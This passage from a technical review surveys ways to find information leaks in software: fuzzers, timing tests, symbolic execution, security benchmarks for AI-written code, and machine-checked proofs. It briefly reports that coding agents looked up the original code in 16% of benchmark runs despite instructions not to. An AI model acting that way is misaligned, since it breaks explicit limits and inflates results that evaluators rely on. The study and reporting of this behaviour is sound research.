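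Later tools test ordinary programs. Many are fuzzers, which run a program on large numbers of partly random inputs and usually keep the inputs that reach new code. NIFuzz, by Blackwell and colleagues, divides each input into a public and a secret part. It repeatedly picks an earlier input and runs the program three more times, once with the public part changed, once with the secret part changed, and once with both changed. It also records the outputs for each public part. Two different outputs for the same public part indicate a leak.

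The secret can also be data left over in memory rather than an ordinary input. In the Heartbleed vulnerability of 2014, the widely used cryptographic library OpenSSL could send an attacker up to about 64 KB of this data per request. To find such leaks, NIFuzz fills unused memory with one pattern of bits, then with the opposite pattern, and checks whether the output changes.

Blackwell and colleagues tested NIFuzz on 14 leaky programs, eight of which had publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. The largest had about 279,000 lines of code. They ran ten 12-hour campaigns on each program and report that the tool found every known leak. For Heartbleed, however, the lowest leakage estimate from the ten campaigns was 0 bits, so at least one campaign seems to have missed it. A single clean result from a fuzzer can therefore be misleading even after 12 hours.

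Pasqua and colleagues tried to make the search less dependent on luck. They measure coverage in pairs of assignments to public variables, since a leak may require two runs to reach different assignments. Their small example has four assignments to its public variable, which make 16 ordered pairs. Only four of these pairs are worth testing. In the others, both runs assign the same constant, or no two runs with equal public inputs can reach both assignments, or the pair repeats another in reverse order.

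Their simpler tool, HyperFuzz, chooses pairs of inputs at random. HyperEvo uses an evolutionary search, which keeps and recombines the inputs that come closest to covering a new pair of places. They compared both with Phosphor, a taint-analysis tool that labels secret data and follows the labels through a single run. The comparison used 34 small Java programs, of which 14 leaked:

| Tool | Leaky programs detected | False alarms |
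|---|---|---|
| HyperEvo | 14 of 14 | 0 |
| HyperFuzz | 12 of 14 | 0 |
| Phosphor | 9 of 14 | 1 |

HyperFuzz missed two programs that leaked only for particular secret values. Phosphor missed the same two and three more, in which the secret affected the output by determining which path the program took, without being copied into the output. Phosphor raised its false alarm on a program that discards the secret part of a number before output, because a labelled value still reached the output. Comparing two runs would show that the secret made no difference.

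These results support comparing runs, but the programs were small, and Pasqua and colleagues had to leave out programs with features their tools could not handle, such as exceptions. If HyperEvo finds no leak and coverage is high, it reports only that the program is "likely safe".

Avoiding false alarms also requires the program to be deterministic. If a program prints the time or a random number, two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the secret. Blackwell and colleagues had this problem with Heartbleed, where one 16-byte block of memory kept changing unpredictably, and they had to add checks to filter out such changes.

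Similar tools look for side channels. DifFuzz, for Java, counts executed instructions as a stand-in for running time. For C and C++, ct-fuzz reports a leak if a secret changes the program's path, and it models the processor's cache, a small, fast memory whose contents affect how long later reads take. *DALC-CT* sorts executed instructions into 13 classes and reports a leak if the count in any class changes between secrets. It classified all 22 test programs correctly and needed at most five runs to expose a leak, but the programs were well-known textbook examples, and the tool ignores the cache and the order of instructions.

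### Comparing noisy running times

Instruction counts are exact, but an attacker with a clock measures running time, which varies even between runs on identical inputs. A difference between two runs therefore doesn't prove that the inputs caused it. Timing tests instead compare two large groups of runs.

The tool dudect measures how many processor cycles each run takes and applies Welch's t-test, a standard statistical test for whether two groups have different means. If the groups have means x̄₁ and x̄₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and sizes n₁ and n₂, the test calculates

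t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The denominator estimates how much the difference between the means would vary by chance. Suppose a leak makes one group 20 cycles slower on average, and the standard deviation in each group is 1,000 cycles. With 1,000 runs per group, t is about 0.45, which is no evidence of a leak. With 100,000 runs per group, t is about 4.5. A value that far from zero would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tests. More measurements can therefore reveal smaller leaks, provided nothing else about the setup differs between the groups.

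A timing test lacks the clear-cut asymmetry of a hypertest, because a failure is strong evidence of a leak but could also come from chance or measurement bias. A pass may mean only that the difference was too small to detect amid the noise.

In *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates*, Adjonyo, Bardin and colleagues (2025) used such tests on digital signature software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is choosing new signature schemes that should resist attacks by quantum computers, and the candidates must not leak their private keys through side channels. The study covered 302 variants of 15 schemes, though not every tool ran on every variant.

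For the timing tests, Adjonyo and colleagues generated random private keys and measured how long the software took to sign a message with each. They split the measurements into two groups by the value of one bit of the key, and repeated this for bits near the beginning, in the middle and near the end. They aimed for about 100,000 measurements per group and reserved processor cores to reduce noise. Besides dudect, they used RTLF, which compares quantiles of the two groups and lets the user set the false-alarm rate, in this case 9%.

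They also used two tools that look for code whose branches or memory accesses depend on secrets. TIMECOP marks the private key in memory and follows it through one run. BINSEC/REL2 compares pairs of runs symbolically, treating part of the key as an unknown instead of giving it a specific value.

The team reported 26 problems to the schemes' developers, who fixed five, acknowledged ten without fixing them, judged nine harmless and gave no answer about the other two. TIMECOP and BINSEC/REL2 found all 26. A timing test cannot identify the line of code that causes a leak, so the team had no practical way to investigate the alerts from timing tests.

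In two of the schemes, LESS and Mirath, the developers fixed leaks even though dudect had raised no alert. The faulty code read from memory at positions that depended on secret values. An attacker running a program on the same machine could learn those positions from the cache, even if the total signing time hardly changed. Alternatively, the leaks may have affected the running time in ways unrelated to the three chosen bits. Testing more bits would help with that, but every extra test adds a chance of a false alarm, and correcting for this makes real leaks harder to detect.

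The two code-checking tools had different weaknesses. The team examined 76 of TIMECOP's alerts by hand and found that 67% were false, because the marked data could not change which branch the program took or which address it read. None of the 24 BINSEC/REL2 alerts they examined was false. But BINSEC/REL2 never finished exploring a program, because it reached the 30-minute limit or ran out of memory, and TIMECOP found 13 real violations in code that BINSEC/REL2 had not reached.

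### What the tester has to decide first

Every relational test depends on someone labelling the data as secret or public. If a tester wrongly labels a secret as public, the test will keep it the same in both runs, so it cannot detect that the secret leaks. If a tester labels public data as secret, the test may report harmless differences.

Many alerts in the signature study were of the second kind. The schemes' private keys include some public values, but the tools treated the whole key as secret. In the CROSS scheme, the tools flagged operations on two matrices that anyone can reconstruct from the public key. A finished signature also depends on the private key but is public by design, so code that converts it to another format can safely take different paths for different signatures. Adjonyo and colleagues ask developers to document the point at which each value stops being secret.

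The labels also determine which inputs to vary. In its password-checking example, *DALC-CT* keeps the secret password fixed and varies the user's guess, although the policy requires the opposite. This makes no difference for that program, because comparing two strings takes the same steps whichever of them is secret. But other programs may take longer for some public inputs than for others without revealing anything about the secret.

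The tester must also decide what the attacker can observe. Even for timing, counting instructions isn't enough, because on some hardware the same instruction can take different amounts of time. On the ARM Cortex-M3 processor, for example, how long one multiplication instruction takes depends on the numbers being multiplied. The KyberSlash attack exploited a similar effect in division.

The 34 Java programs came with labels for secret and public variables. The SWE-bench format does not require such labels, so anyone adding relational tests to a benchmark of that kind would first have to write a security policy for each task.

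### Policies that no finite set of runs can refute

Some secrecy policies are outside the reach of k-hypertests for any k. The main example is John McLean's version of non-interference, known as generalized non-interference, in which any two traces require a third that combines them:

∀ t₁, t₂ ∈ T, ∃ t₃ ∈ T: secretInputs(t₃) = secretInputs(t₁) and publicEvents(t₃) = publicEvents(t₂)

Suppose a program has one secret bit and outputs either 0 or 1, with some randomness. A tester runs it 1,000 times with each value of the secret. Both outputs occur when the secret is 0, but the output is 1 every time when the secret is 1. The policy requires that some run with secret 1 output 0, because otherwise an observer who sees a 0 knows that the secret is 0. The tester hasn't seen such a run, but it might be rare and could still appear on the next attempt.

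Generalized non-interference is therefore not a safety hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider classify it as hyperliveness, which means any finite set of partial runs is compatible with some system that satisfies the policy. They prove the same for a family of policies that require additional runs to be possible. Mean response time over all executions is also hyperliveness, since enough fast responses in future runs could bring down any average seen so far.

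A tester can still get evidence of a violation by assuming how often the missing output should occur. If it should occur in at least 1% of runs, the probability of not seeing it in 1,000 independent runs is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Its absence would be strong evidence against the program, but this depends on the assumed 1%, and generalized non-interference doesn't specify any probabilities. The tester could instead check observational determinism. Two runs can show a violation of that property, but it also forbids harmless randomness.

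### Searching for a run that does not exist

A tool that can read the program's code can instead look for violations of policies with the pattern "for all runs, there exists another run", as Correnson, Nießen and colleagues (2024) do in *Finding ∀∃ Hyperbugs using Symbolic Execution*. Their introductory example is a program that counts votes for candidates A and B. Because of a typo, a vote for B sets B's total to A's total plus one. The policy requires the program to treat the candidates symmetrically, so that for every run there is another in which the two totals are swapped at every step.

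If the first vote is for A and the second for B, the totals are 1–0 and then 1–2. The matching run would have to show 0–1 and then 2–1. Only a first vote for B gives 0–1, and the next vote leads to either 1–1 or 0–1, so no matching run exists. With two votes, checking all four possible runs can establish this, but real programs usually have far too many runs to check.

Symbolic execution replaces the program's inputs with symbols and collects the conditions under which the program follows each path. One formula can then stand for every run along that path. The tool by Correnson and colleagues takes a path for the first run and builds a second formula stating that no run matches the first. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, then looks for inputs that make both formulas true. If it finds them, the tool returns a concrete run and a formula showing why that run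 has no match.

Symbolic execution works from the program's code and can account for all runs up to a chosen length. This is compatible with Clarkson and Schneider's result, which concerns an observer who has seen only some of the runs.

The method is guaranteed to find a violation under three assumptions:

- The violation shows within a chosen number of observation points, the places in the program where the tool compares runs.
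- The program always reaches those points within some bounded number of steps, if it reaches them at all.
- The solver can decide every formula that arises, which is possible for some kinds of arithmetic but not for all.

Correnson and colleagues tried their tool on 15 small programs with known violations, including violations of generalized non-interference. It found the violations in 14 programs, taking less than 0.2 seconds for each. The remaining program can loop forever without reaching its observation point, which breaks the second assumption. The tool also handled harder examples that the team wrote, one of which required checking 2,048 combinations of paths and took about 11 seconds.

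All of these programs use a simple language made for the prototype, with integers as the only data. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the length of a run, so large programs would be much harder to analyse. Even if the tool finds no violation, the policy could still fail at a later observation point.

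## The view that most vulnerabilities show in a single run

Comparing runs takes work, because someone has to label the secrets, plan the repeated inputs and decide what an attacker can see. People who hold the third view agree that some policies require this, but they think such policies account for few of the ways software goes wrong. They think functional pass rates mislead mainly because functional tests contain no attacks. Testers can add security tests, each written to fail if a particular vulnerability is present, and nearly all of these need only one run to give a result.

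Hillel Wayne, who advises companies on formal models of software, estimates in his newsletter, Computer Things, that hyperproperties make up "a vanishingly small percentage" of what engineers care about in a system. In 2024, he worked with a client that had modelled a system with a flag that was supposed to make it move more readily from one state to another. Checking this means comparing behaviours that differ only in the flag, so the requirement is a hyperproperty. Wayne and the client got to it only after checking at least a dozen simpler and more important requirements, none of them hyperproperties.

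Wayne gives two more reasons why engineers rarely discuss hyperproperties: most specification languages can't express them, and checking them takes a lot of resources. Both could also make hyperproperties seem rarer than they are, because engineers have little reason to write down a requirement their tools can't check. Wayne makes an exception for functions, because a test can call a function twice.

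This is one consultant's impression of system design in general, and secrecy probably matters more in security than in most engineering. The weaknesses that security researchers catalogue are a better check.

### Sorting weakness types

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue run by the American non-profit MITRE, gives each type of software weakness a number. The version released in October 2026 has 956 active entries, according to Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*. One can sort the common types by the evidence a tester would need to show a violation:

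| Evidence needed | Weakness types, with CWE numbers | What the tester looks for |
|---|---|---|
| One run | Out-of-bounds write (787), use after free (416), SQL injection (89), operating-system command injection (78), path traversal (22), unsafe deserialization (502) | A forbidden event, such as a write outside a buffer or a command that the attacker supplied |
| A comparison of a few runs | Observable timing discrepancy (208), other observable discrepancies (203), some exposure of data to the wrong session (488) | Two runs that differ only in a secret but look different to the attacker |
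| The distribution over many runs | Insufficiently random values (330), predictable seed (337) | Values that repeat or cluster more than a sound generator's would |

A weakness can belong in the top row even if the program's output looks normal. In path traversal, an attacker supplies a file path that leads out of the permitted folder. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows two programs that both respond to such a path by returning nothing and exiting normally. One rejected the path, while the other tried to open the file and failed. A single run is enough to tell them apart, but only if the trace includes attempts to open files.

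The same flaw can also belong in different rows, depending on what the tester records. NIFuzz found Heartbleed, which leaked secrets, by comparing outputs. But the underlying fault was an out-of-bounds read, so a tool that checks every memory access could flag it in one run.

Many leaks between users also show in one run, if the tester plants a recognisable secret. NocoBase, a platform for building business software, used to paste record keys into the text of database queries. An attacker could create a key that contained a query and use it to read other tables. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that stores a secret in another table, makes a request with such a key, and fails if the secret comes back. A long random secret almost never appears in a reply by coincidence, so the tester doesn't need a second run.

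A planted marker detects a leak only if the program copies the marked data into its output. It would miss the leak in the earlier payroll service, whose page count reveals something about salaries even though no salary appears in the reply. Wrong-session exposure therefore belongs in the top row when one user's data appears in another user's response, and in the middle row when the data only affects that response.

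Predictability is harder to detect from one run. Suppose a website generates password-reset tokens with a random number generator seeded with the time in seconds. Each token looks random, but an attacker who knows the hour in which the site made one has only 3,600 seeds to try. A tester who suspects that the seed comes from the clock can hold the clock fixed and request two tokens. If they match, the generator is almost certainly faulty. A tester who doesn't suspect this would need a large sample of tokens and might still see nothing wrong.

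### The disputed case of access control

In a common access-control fault, Bob changes the number in a web address and sees Alice's invoice. This violates two different policies: a relational one, that Alice's data must not affect Bob's responses, and a single-run one, that Bob must not read records he has no right to read.

If the access rule is that only an invoice's owner may read it, a single successful request by Bob for Alice's invoice breaks the rule. Non-interference is stricter. Suppose the service returns "forbidden" when Bob asks for Alice's invoice and "not found" when he asks for one that doesn't exist. Neither reply breaks the access rule, but Bob can learn from the difference which invoice numbers are in use. A tester has to compare a run in which the invoice exists with one in which it doesn't to detect this leak.

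Comparing runs can't replace a missing access rule, because a service may be right to give two users different replies to the same request. Somebody has to decide who may see what, and once they write this down, access control is a trace property.

A case from Wang and colleagues shows that tests can miss a vulnerability even when it shows in a single run. Sentry, a service that monitors software for errors, lets companies log in through an outside identity provider. If the provider reports an email address that already has a Sentry account, Sentry offers to link that account to the outside identity. It should do so only if the account's owner is the person logged in. Four solutions written by AI models checked only that somebody was logged in. All four passed the Sentry developers' test, which tried the attack while logged out. A test that logged in as a different user took over the victim's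 account in all four. Each attack is a single run, but the developers' test tried only one kind of attacker.

Elsewhere in the same study, Wang and colleagues counted a very similar check as a mistake. The vulnerability let a logged-out user act on any account, but the test also required the program to stop a logged-in user from acting on someone else's account. Wang and colleagues judged that this second requirement went beyond the vulnerability. Testers can agree that a single run is enough evidence and still disagree about what the rule covers.

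### How researchers build and check security tests

Benchmarks for secure coding pair functional tests with security tests and are usually built from vulnerabilities that developers have already fixed. AuraForge automates much of this work, mainly to produce training tasks for coding agents. It removes the affected feature from the project and writes a request for the feature without mentioning the vulnerability. One AI agent then reads the public records about the vulnerability, without seeing the code, and describes an effect that must never occur and the different ways an attacker might cause it. A second agent turns these into tests.

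AuraForge runs the resulting suite on the vulnerable version and the fixed version, each in a fresh environment. It accepts the suite only if both runs finish without test errors and at least one test fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the fixed one. SWE-bench selects fail-to-pass tests in a similar way, but for ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. AuraForge's rule allows a test to run the program more than once. A relational test of the payroll function would qualify, since it would fail on the leaky version and pass on one whose page count ignored salaries.

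The rule checks a suite against only two programs, and Wang and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient. For example, loading a model file in Keras, a machine-learning library, could run code that an attacker had hidden in the file. The developers' fix refused to load such files, and their test passes only if the error message contains the words "arbitrary code execution". The test correctly separates the two historical versions, but it failed two AI-written solutions that blocked the attack. One used different words in its error message, and the other loaded the file through a restricted loader that could not run the hidden code.

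To find out how often this happens, Wang and colleagues ran the developers' test suites and AuraForge's on 2,450 AI-written solutions that had passed the functional tests. The two sets of suites agreed on 2,271 solutions, and the researchers took those shared results as correct. For the other 179, a language model attacked each solution and classified it as secure or insecure. The researchers checked 33 of these classifications by hand and overturned two.

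| | Developers' suites | AuraForge's suites |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 1,815 vulnerable solutions rejected | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Share of the 635 secure solutions rejected | 16.7% | 2.8% |

Security tests can therefore detect a known vulnerability in programs the test writers never saw, which is good evidence for the third view. However, if a vulnerable solution passed both suites, the study counted it as secure. A leak that shows only when runs are compared would be missing from the 1,815 unless at least one suite happened to compare them.

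Most of the errors the study could detect were ordinary. Of the developers' 30 misses, 23 came from tests that tried only one input or one path through the code. Of AuraForge's 25 misses, 14 came from checks that could not observe the fault, often because the test had replaced part of the program with a stand-in. For example, one vulnerability arose when a web client followed redirects, but the client's stand-in never followed them.

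### What happens when models face both kinds of test

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI agents write code that passes both functional and security tests. It starts from 150 real vulnerabilities, 115 of them public and 35 based on faults that security experts had found in their own companies' code. Each vulnerability became three tasks, which were to fill in a function, write a whole file, or rebuild a larger part of the program. The instructions describe what the code should do and never mention security. On average, a vulnerability has about 11 functional tests and 7 security tests, all hidden from the agent. The security tests attack the running program.

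Wu and colleagues' validation is stricter than AuraForge's. The functional tests must pass on both the vulnerable and the fixed version, while the security tests must fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the fixed one. Many of the security tests in the collection they drew on searched the source code for particular words, so a program could pass by including the right comment. They had experts rewrite the tests. They then pasted the lines of each fix into the vulnerable code as comments, which don't affect what the program does, and dropped any task whose security tests passed as a result.

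Six agents attempted all 450 tasks once. The last column gives the share of functionally correct solutions that also passed the security tests:

| Model | Passed functional tests | Passed both kinds | Secure share of functional passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 410 (91.1%) | 113 (25.1%) | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 401 (89.1%) | 111 (24.7%) | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 402 (89.3%) | 99 (22.0%) | 24.6% |
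| GLM-5.3 | 392 (87.1%) | 96 (21.3%) | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 331 (73.6%) | 81 (18.0%) | 24.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 411 (91.3%) | 74 (16.4%) | 18.0% |
| All six | 2,347 (86.9%) | 574 (21.3%) | 24.5% |

About three quarters of the working solutions were vulnerable to the attack. Kimi-K3 had the highest functional pass rate but the lowest rate of passing both functional and security tests, so ranking these models by functional tests would put the least secure one first.

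The difference between secure and vulnerable code can be small. In one task, the agents had to rewrite a service that attaches storage devices by running the system's `mount` command. All six versions passed the functional tests. Four gave the storage paths to the command as separate arguments. The other two built a single line of text and gave it to a command interpreter, so an attacker could save a path containing a semicolon and a second command, and the service would run both commands. The security tests save such a path and check for the second command's output.

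For every task, Wu and colleagues chose a vulnerability that their functional tests miss, and among public vulnerabilities they favoured those in large projects with extensive fixes. The 24.5% shows that agents often introduce these vulnerabilities, and that tests which replay an attack catch them. Because the tasks were selected this way, the figure doesn't estimate how much AI-written code is insecure in general.

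Functional tests also did not show a large improvement in security. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four of the models, adding one sentence that asked for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6-Sol's joint rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while its functional pass rate fell from 89.1% to 87.6%. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 gained 16 to 17 points on the joint measure, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one.

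Other benchmarks show the same kind of gap, though its size varies. DualGauge has 307 tasks, each with about six functional and six security tests. Models get a plain-language description of each task and no existing code. In Python, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort wrote functional code for 38.6% of the tasks and code that was both functional and secure for 14.8%. Codex, an agent running GPT-5.4, reached 46.7% and 24.3%. About 38% of GPT-5's functional solutions and 52% of Codex's were also secure. A language model judges the security tests from a record of each execution. Patir and colleagues checked 307 of its functional and security verdicts against human labels and found 36 errors.

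SecureVibeBench has 105 tasks in C and C++. Wang and colleagues describe it as combining functional tests with proof-of-concept exploits and static analysis, which inspects code without running it. In the review *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reports that even the best agent produced few solutions that were both correct and secure.

The setup can change the results considerably. On SusVibes, a set of 186 Python tasks, Kadam found that leading agents wrote working but insecure code about 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues' results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same benchmark imply about 63%. Wang and colleagues also found that when agents had access to a project's history and the internet, they looked up the original code in 16% of runs, despite instructions not to. Some passes on such benchmarks may therefore reflect copying.

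### How many tasks concern a relational weakness

The published lists of weakness types show roughly how often these benchmarks test for relational weaknesses. None of the 24 types in Last Secure Code Benchmark covers timing or data crossing between sessions. The closest is information exposure (CWE-200), which accounts for 24 of the 450 tasks, but this broad type includes plain disclosure, which a single run can show. Access through a user-controlled key (CWE-639), the type in the invoice example, accounts for another 21. Even if both types were entirely relational, they would make up 10% of the benchmark.

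CWE-bench, a benchmark for repairing vulnerabilities in existing code, is much broader, with 250 tasks across 185 types. It includes exposure of data to the wrong session (488) and caches that contain sensitive information (524), but neither of the observable-discrepancy types (203 and 208). Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues give task counts only for groups of types. Every listed type has at least one task, and the group totals allow at most 6 tasks for type 488 and 12 for type 524. Between 2 and 18 tasks, or 1% to 7%, are therefore candidates. By the same reasoning, another 4 to 9 tasks cover the four types that concern predictable values (329, 330, 337 and 760).

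In AuraForge's comparison of suites, 25 of the 347 tasks (7%) fall under information exposure. Patir and colleagues summarise DualGauge's 90 types without mentioning timing. Both are consistent with Wayne's impression that hyperproperties are a small part of what goes wrong.

However, the counts are biased toward vulnerabilities that show in a single run. A vulnerability usually enters these benchmarks because somebody noticed it, recorded it and wrote an exploit or a fix. A leak that shows only when runs are compared is harder to notice, so it is less likely to be recorded. CWE-bench's researchers inject their own vulnerabilities, but they also need an exploit that demonstrates each one. The lists are therefore better evidence of which weaknesses people find and can test than of which ones models write. To learn which ones models write, researchers need to compare runs of the models' own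 code.

Models can also do badly in a small category. Across the six agents in Last Secure Code Benchmark, 127 of 144 attempts at the information-exposure tasks passed the functional tests, but only one of those also passed the security tests. For memory errors, 44% of the attempts that passed the functional tests were also secure. Asking for secure code hardly helped with information exposure. Wu and colleagues suggest that careful programmers routinely include bounds checks, whereas knowing which data a reply may reveal requires thinking about how people will use the program. The result rests on eight vulnerabilities, but it suggests that counting tasks understates how much secrecy contributes to the gap.

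### Weaknesses that nobody named

People who hold the third view have to accept that a security test covers only a weakness somebody named in advance. AuraForge's agents start from the public record of one vulnerability. Each test in DualGauge specifies one attack and an effect that the attack must not have. Wu and colleagues' tests check for the vulnerability the original developers had to fix, and a program that passes them may have other vulnerabilities.

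Even for a named weakness, the tests may cover too few variations. The JavaScript library defu fills in missing settings from defaults, and a flaw let an attacker inject properties such as administrator status. The developers' test put the malicious object in the first argument. An AI-written solution passed because it happened to block that one case, though it left the faulty line in place. AuraForge's suite of 37 tests also covered the other positions, and eight tests failed.

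CWE-bench covers 183 of the 956 active entries in the catalogue, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues say another 511 would fit its existing format. Those include weaknesses that a tester could check for by comparing runs.

Even with a longer list, passing the tests wouldn't guarantee security in general. The security tests for the `mount` service check that an attacker cannot inject a command through a stored path. A version that passes them might still let the wrong user attach a device, or take longer to reply when a confidential folder exists.

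## The view that certification needs proof

Relational tests and security tests both sample a program's executions, and people who hold the fourth view don't think a sample is enough. They want a machine-checked proof, which is a chain of logical steps from a precise description of the program to the conclusion that it satisfies the policy. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms each step.

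In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should include tasks with a formal specification (a mathematical statement of what the code must do) and require a proof that the model's code meets it. They would keep tests too, and they don't claim that every task can have a proof today.

Those who think certification needs proof argue that however much tests improve, they will still miss some faults. When researchers added tests to HumanEval, an early benchmark of short functions, about a third of the previously passing solutions failed. SWE-bench has been through several similar revisions. Each revision catches real faults, but newer models then write code with faults that the new tests miss.

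### How a proof covers inputs that nobody tried

For nearly a decade, Java's standard binary search calculated the middle of a range as (lo + hi) / 2. Java's ordinary integers go up to 2³¹ − 1, so if lo and hi are both 2³⁰, their sum is one too large and wraps round to a negative number. As Amrollahi and colleagues note, the tests never used inputs large enough to trigger this.

The usual repair is lo + (hi − lo) / 2. Suppose that 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ≤ 2³¹ − 1. Three steps prove that the new expression always gives a number in the range:

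1. hi − lo is at least 0 and at most hi, so it doesn't overflow.
2. Half of that, rounded down, is at least 0 and at most hi − lo.
3. Adding lo gives a number between lo and hi, so this doesn't overflow either.

No step depends on particular values, so the proof covers all of the roughly 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs of lo and hi. The same thing can't be proved about the old expression, because lo + hi can exceed the limit.

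Proof also avoids a limit on algorithms. Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers any property of what programs do, such as whether they ever stop, that some programs have and others don't. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. A proof checker receives a finished proof along with the program and the specification, so it only has to confirm that each step follows from the rules. For example, one can prove that a loop ends by naming a whole number that shrinks in every round and never goes below zero. The checker then only has to confirm that this holds for that loop.

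The hard part is then finding the proof. No method finds one for every correct program, so a missing proof is not evidence of a fault. Amrollahi and colleagues describe the advantage as "sound acceptance, not complete decision".

It also doesn't matter who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), *Prediction*, gives this as the reason proofs suit language models so well. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

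Exhaustive testing can also cover every execution of a small deterministic program such as the four-digit PIN checker, but most programs have too many inputs to test them all.

### The Verina and VeriBench experiment

Amrollahi and colleagues used two benchmarks, Verina (189 tasks) and VeriBench (153 tasks), to see how often models can supply such proofs. Each task is to write one function in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The specification has a precondition, which describes the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which relates the output to the input. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each wrote one program per task.

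If a program passed its tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove that the program meets the specification on every allowed input. The model saw the checker's error messages between attempts. If the model failed, it had up to 50 more attempts to prove the opposite by finding an allowed input on which the program breaks the specification.

| Outcome | Claude Opus 4.6, Verina | Claude Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, Verina | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
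|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 29 (15.3%) | 1 (0.7%) | 35 (18.5%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the tests, no proof either way | 113 (59.8%) | 59 (38.6%) | 101 (53.4%) | 43 (28.1%) |
| Failed a test | 10 (5.3%) | 61 (39.9%) | 8 (4.2%) | 52 (34.0%) |
| Failed before testing | 37 (19.6%) | 32 (20.9%) | 45 (23.8%) | 57 (37.3%) |

Across both models and benchmarks, 382 programs passed their tests and the models proved none of them wrong, so the experiment gives no example of tests accepting incorrect code. Amrollahi and colleagues concede that most of the undecided programs are probably correct, and report that every one they inspected was. They argue that a user still has no verified reason to trust any of them.

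The results are better evidence about the provers than about the tests, and the setup limited the provers. Each response was limited to 4,096 tokens, a few pages of text, and each run of the checker to two minutes. In a smaller comparison on 20 Verina tasks, successive models passed all or nearly all of the tests, while the share of tasks with a successful proof stayed in single digits up to Claude Opus 4.7.

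### A bug that sorted lists hide

Amrollahi and colleagues also wrote Lean specifications for six bugs from SWE-bench. One bug was in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, in a function that lists the derangements of a list. A derangement is a reordering in which no item stays in its original position. For example, the only derangement of [1, 0] is [0, 1].

The faulty code compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. Given [1, 0], it accepted [1, 0], in which nothing has moved, and rejected the correct answer, [0, 1]. The bug didn't show when the list was already sorted, because the sorted copy was then identical to the list.

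The specification covers every list and every candidate:

∀ list, candidate: if the filter accepts the candidate, then candidate[i] ≠ list[i] at every position i

The researchers proved that the corrected filter satisfies this, and used [1, 0] to prove that the old one doesn't. The six specifications have a median length of 28 lines.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. The six came from about twenty attempts, and the proofs concern short Lean models of the functions rather than the Python code. Each specification targets one known bug, so a filter that rejected every candidate would satisfy this one. The tests that accepted the faulty code were SymPy's tests from before the fix. SWE-bench also has fail-to-pass tests for each task, and a single one with an unsorted list is enough to catch this bug. The specification still has the advantage of covering other lists on which a future version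 might go wrong.

### What provers have done since

*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by the software verification company Galois, describes an earlier stage, when Anthropic's Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to act as its project manager. The developers of Lean (2026) reported in June that the computer scientist Ilya Sergey had used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to verify part of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. The verification took 27 working days and ran to 39,000 lines. Without AI, it would have taken an estimated five to six months. Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies.

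Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a much larger proof from September. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. The low proof rates on Verina's short functions therefore reflect much weaker models and much smaller budgets than those used in later work.

In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applied this ability to existing software. In a project with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. A fuzz test passes many generated inputs to a library through a small program called an entry point. The project turned the expected result of each test into a theorem about all inputs up to a set size.

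According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The theorems have these bounds:

- They cover 239 entry points, not every way of using the libraries.
- The input must be smaller than 64 MB.
- The program runs as a single thread, with its libraries built in, on a RISC-V processor.
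- Linux behaves as the project's model describes, and the program has a fixed amount of memory.

The work took a few weeks. The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs run to about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. This supports the fourth view better than the Verina experiment does, because the attempt to prove a property exposed faults that extensive testing had not found.

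### The theorem has to compare runs

Freedom from crashes, memory errors and failed assertions is a trace property. A proof of it covers every run, but it is still a claim about each run separately. The payroll function from the earlier examples never crashes, and one could prove that it always returns the right number of pages, but it would still reveal whether the top salary has six digits. A proof that the early-exit PIN checker always answers correctly would establish the same fact as the 10⁸ functional tests and leave the same leak undetected.

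A proof of memory safety rules out leaks that depend on memory errors. Heartbleed needed an out-of-bounds read, so a program with such a proof could not have that flaw. The proof doesn't rule out leaks in which a program reads only its own data and then reveals too much of it.

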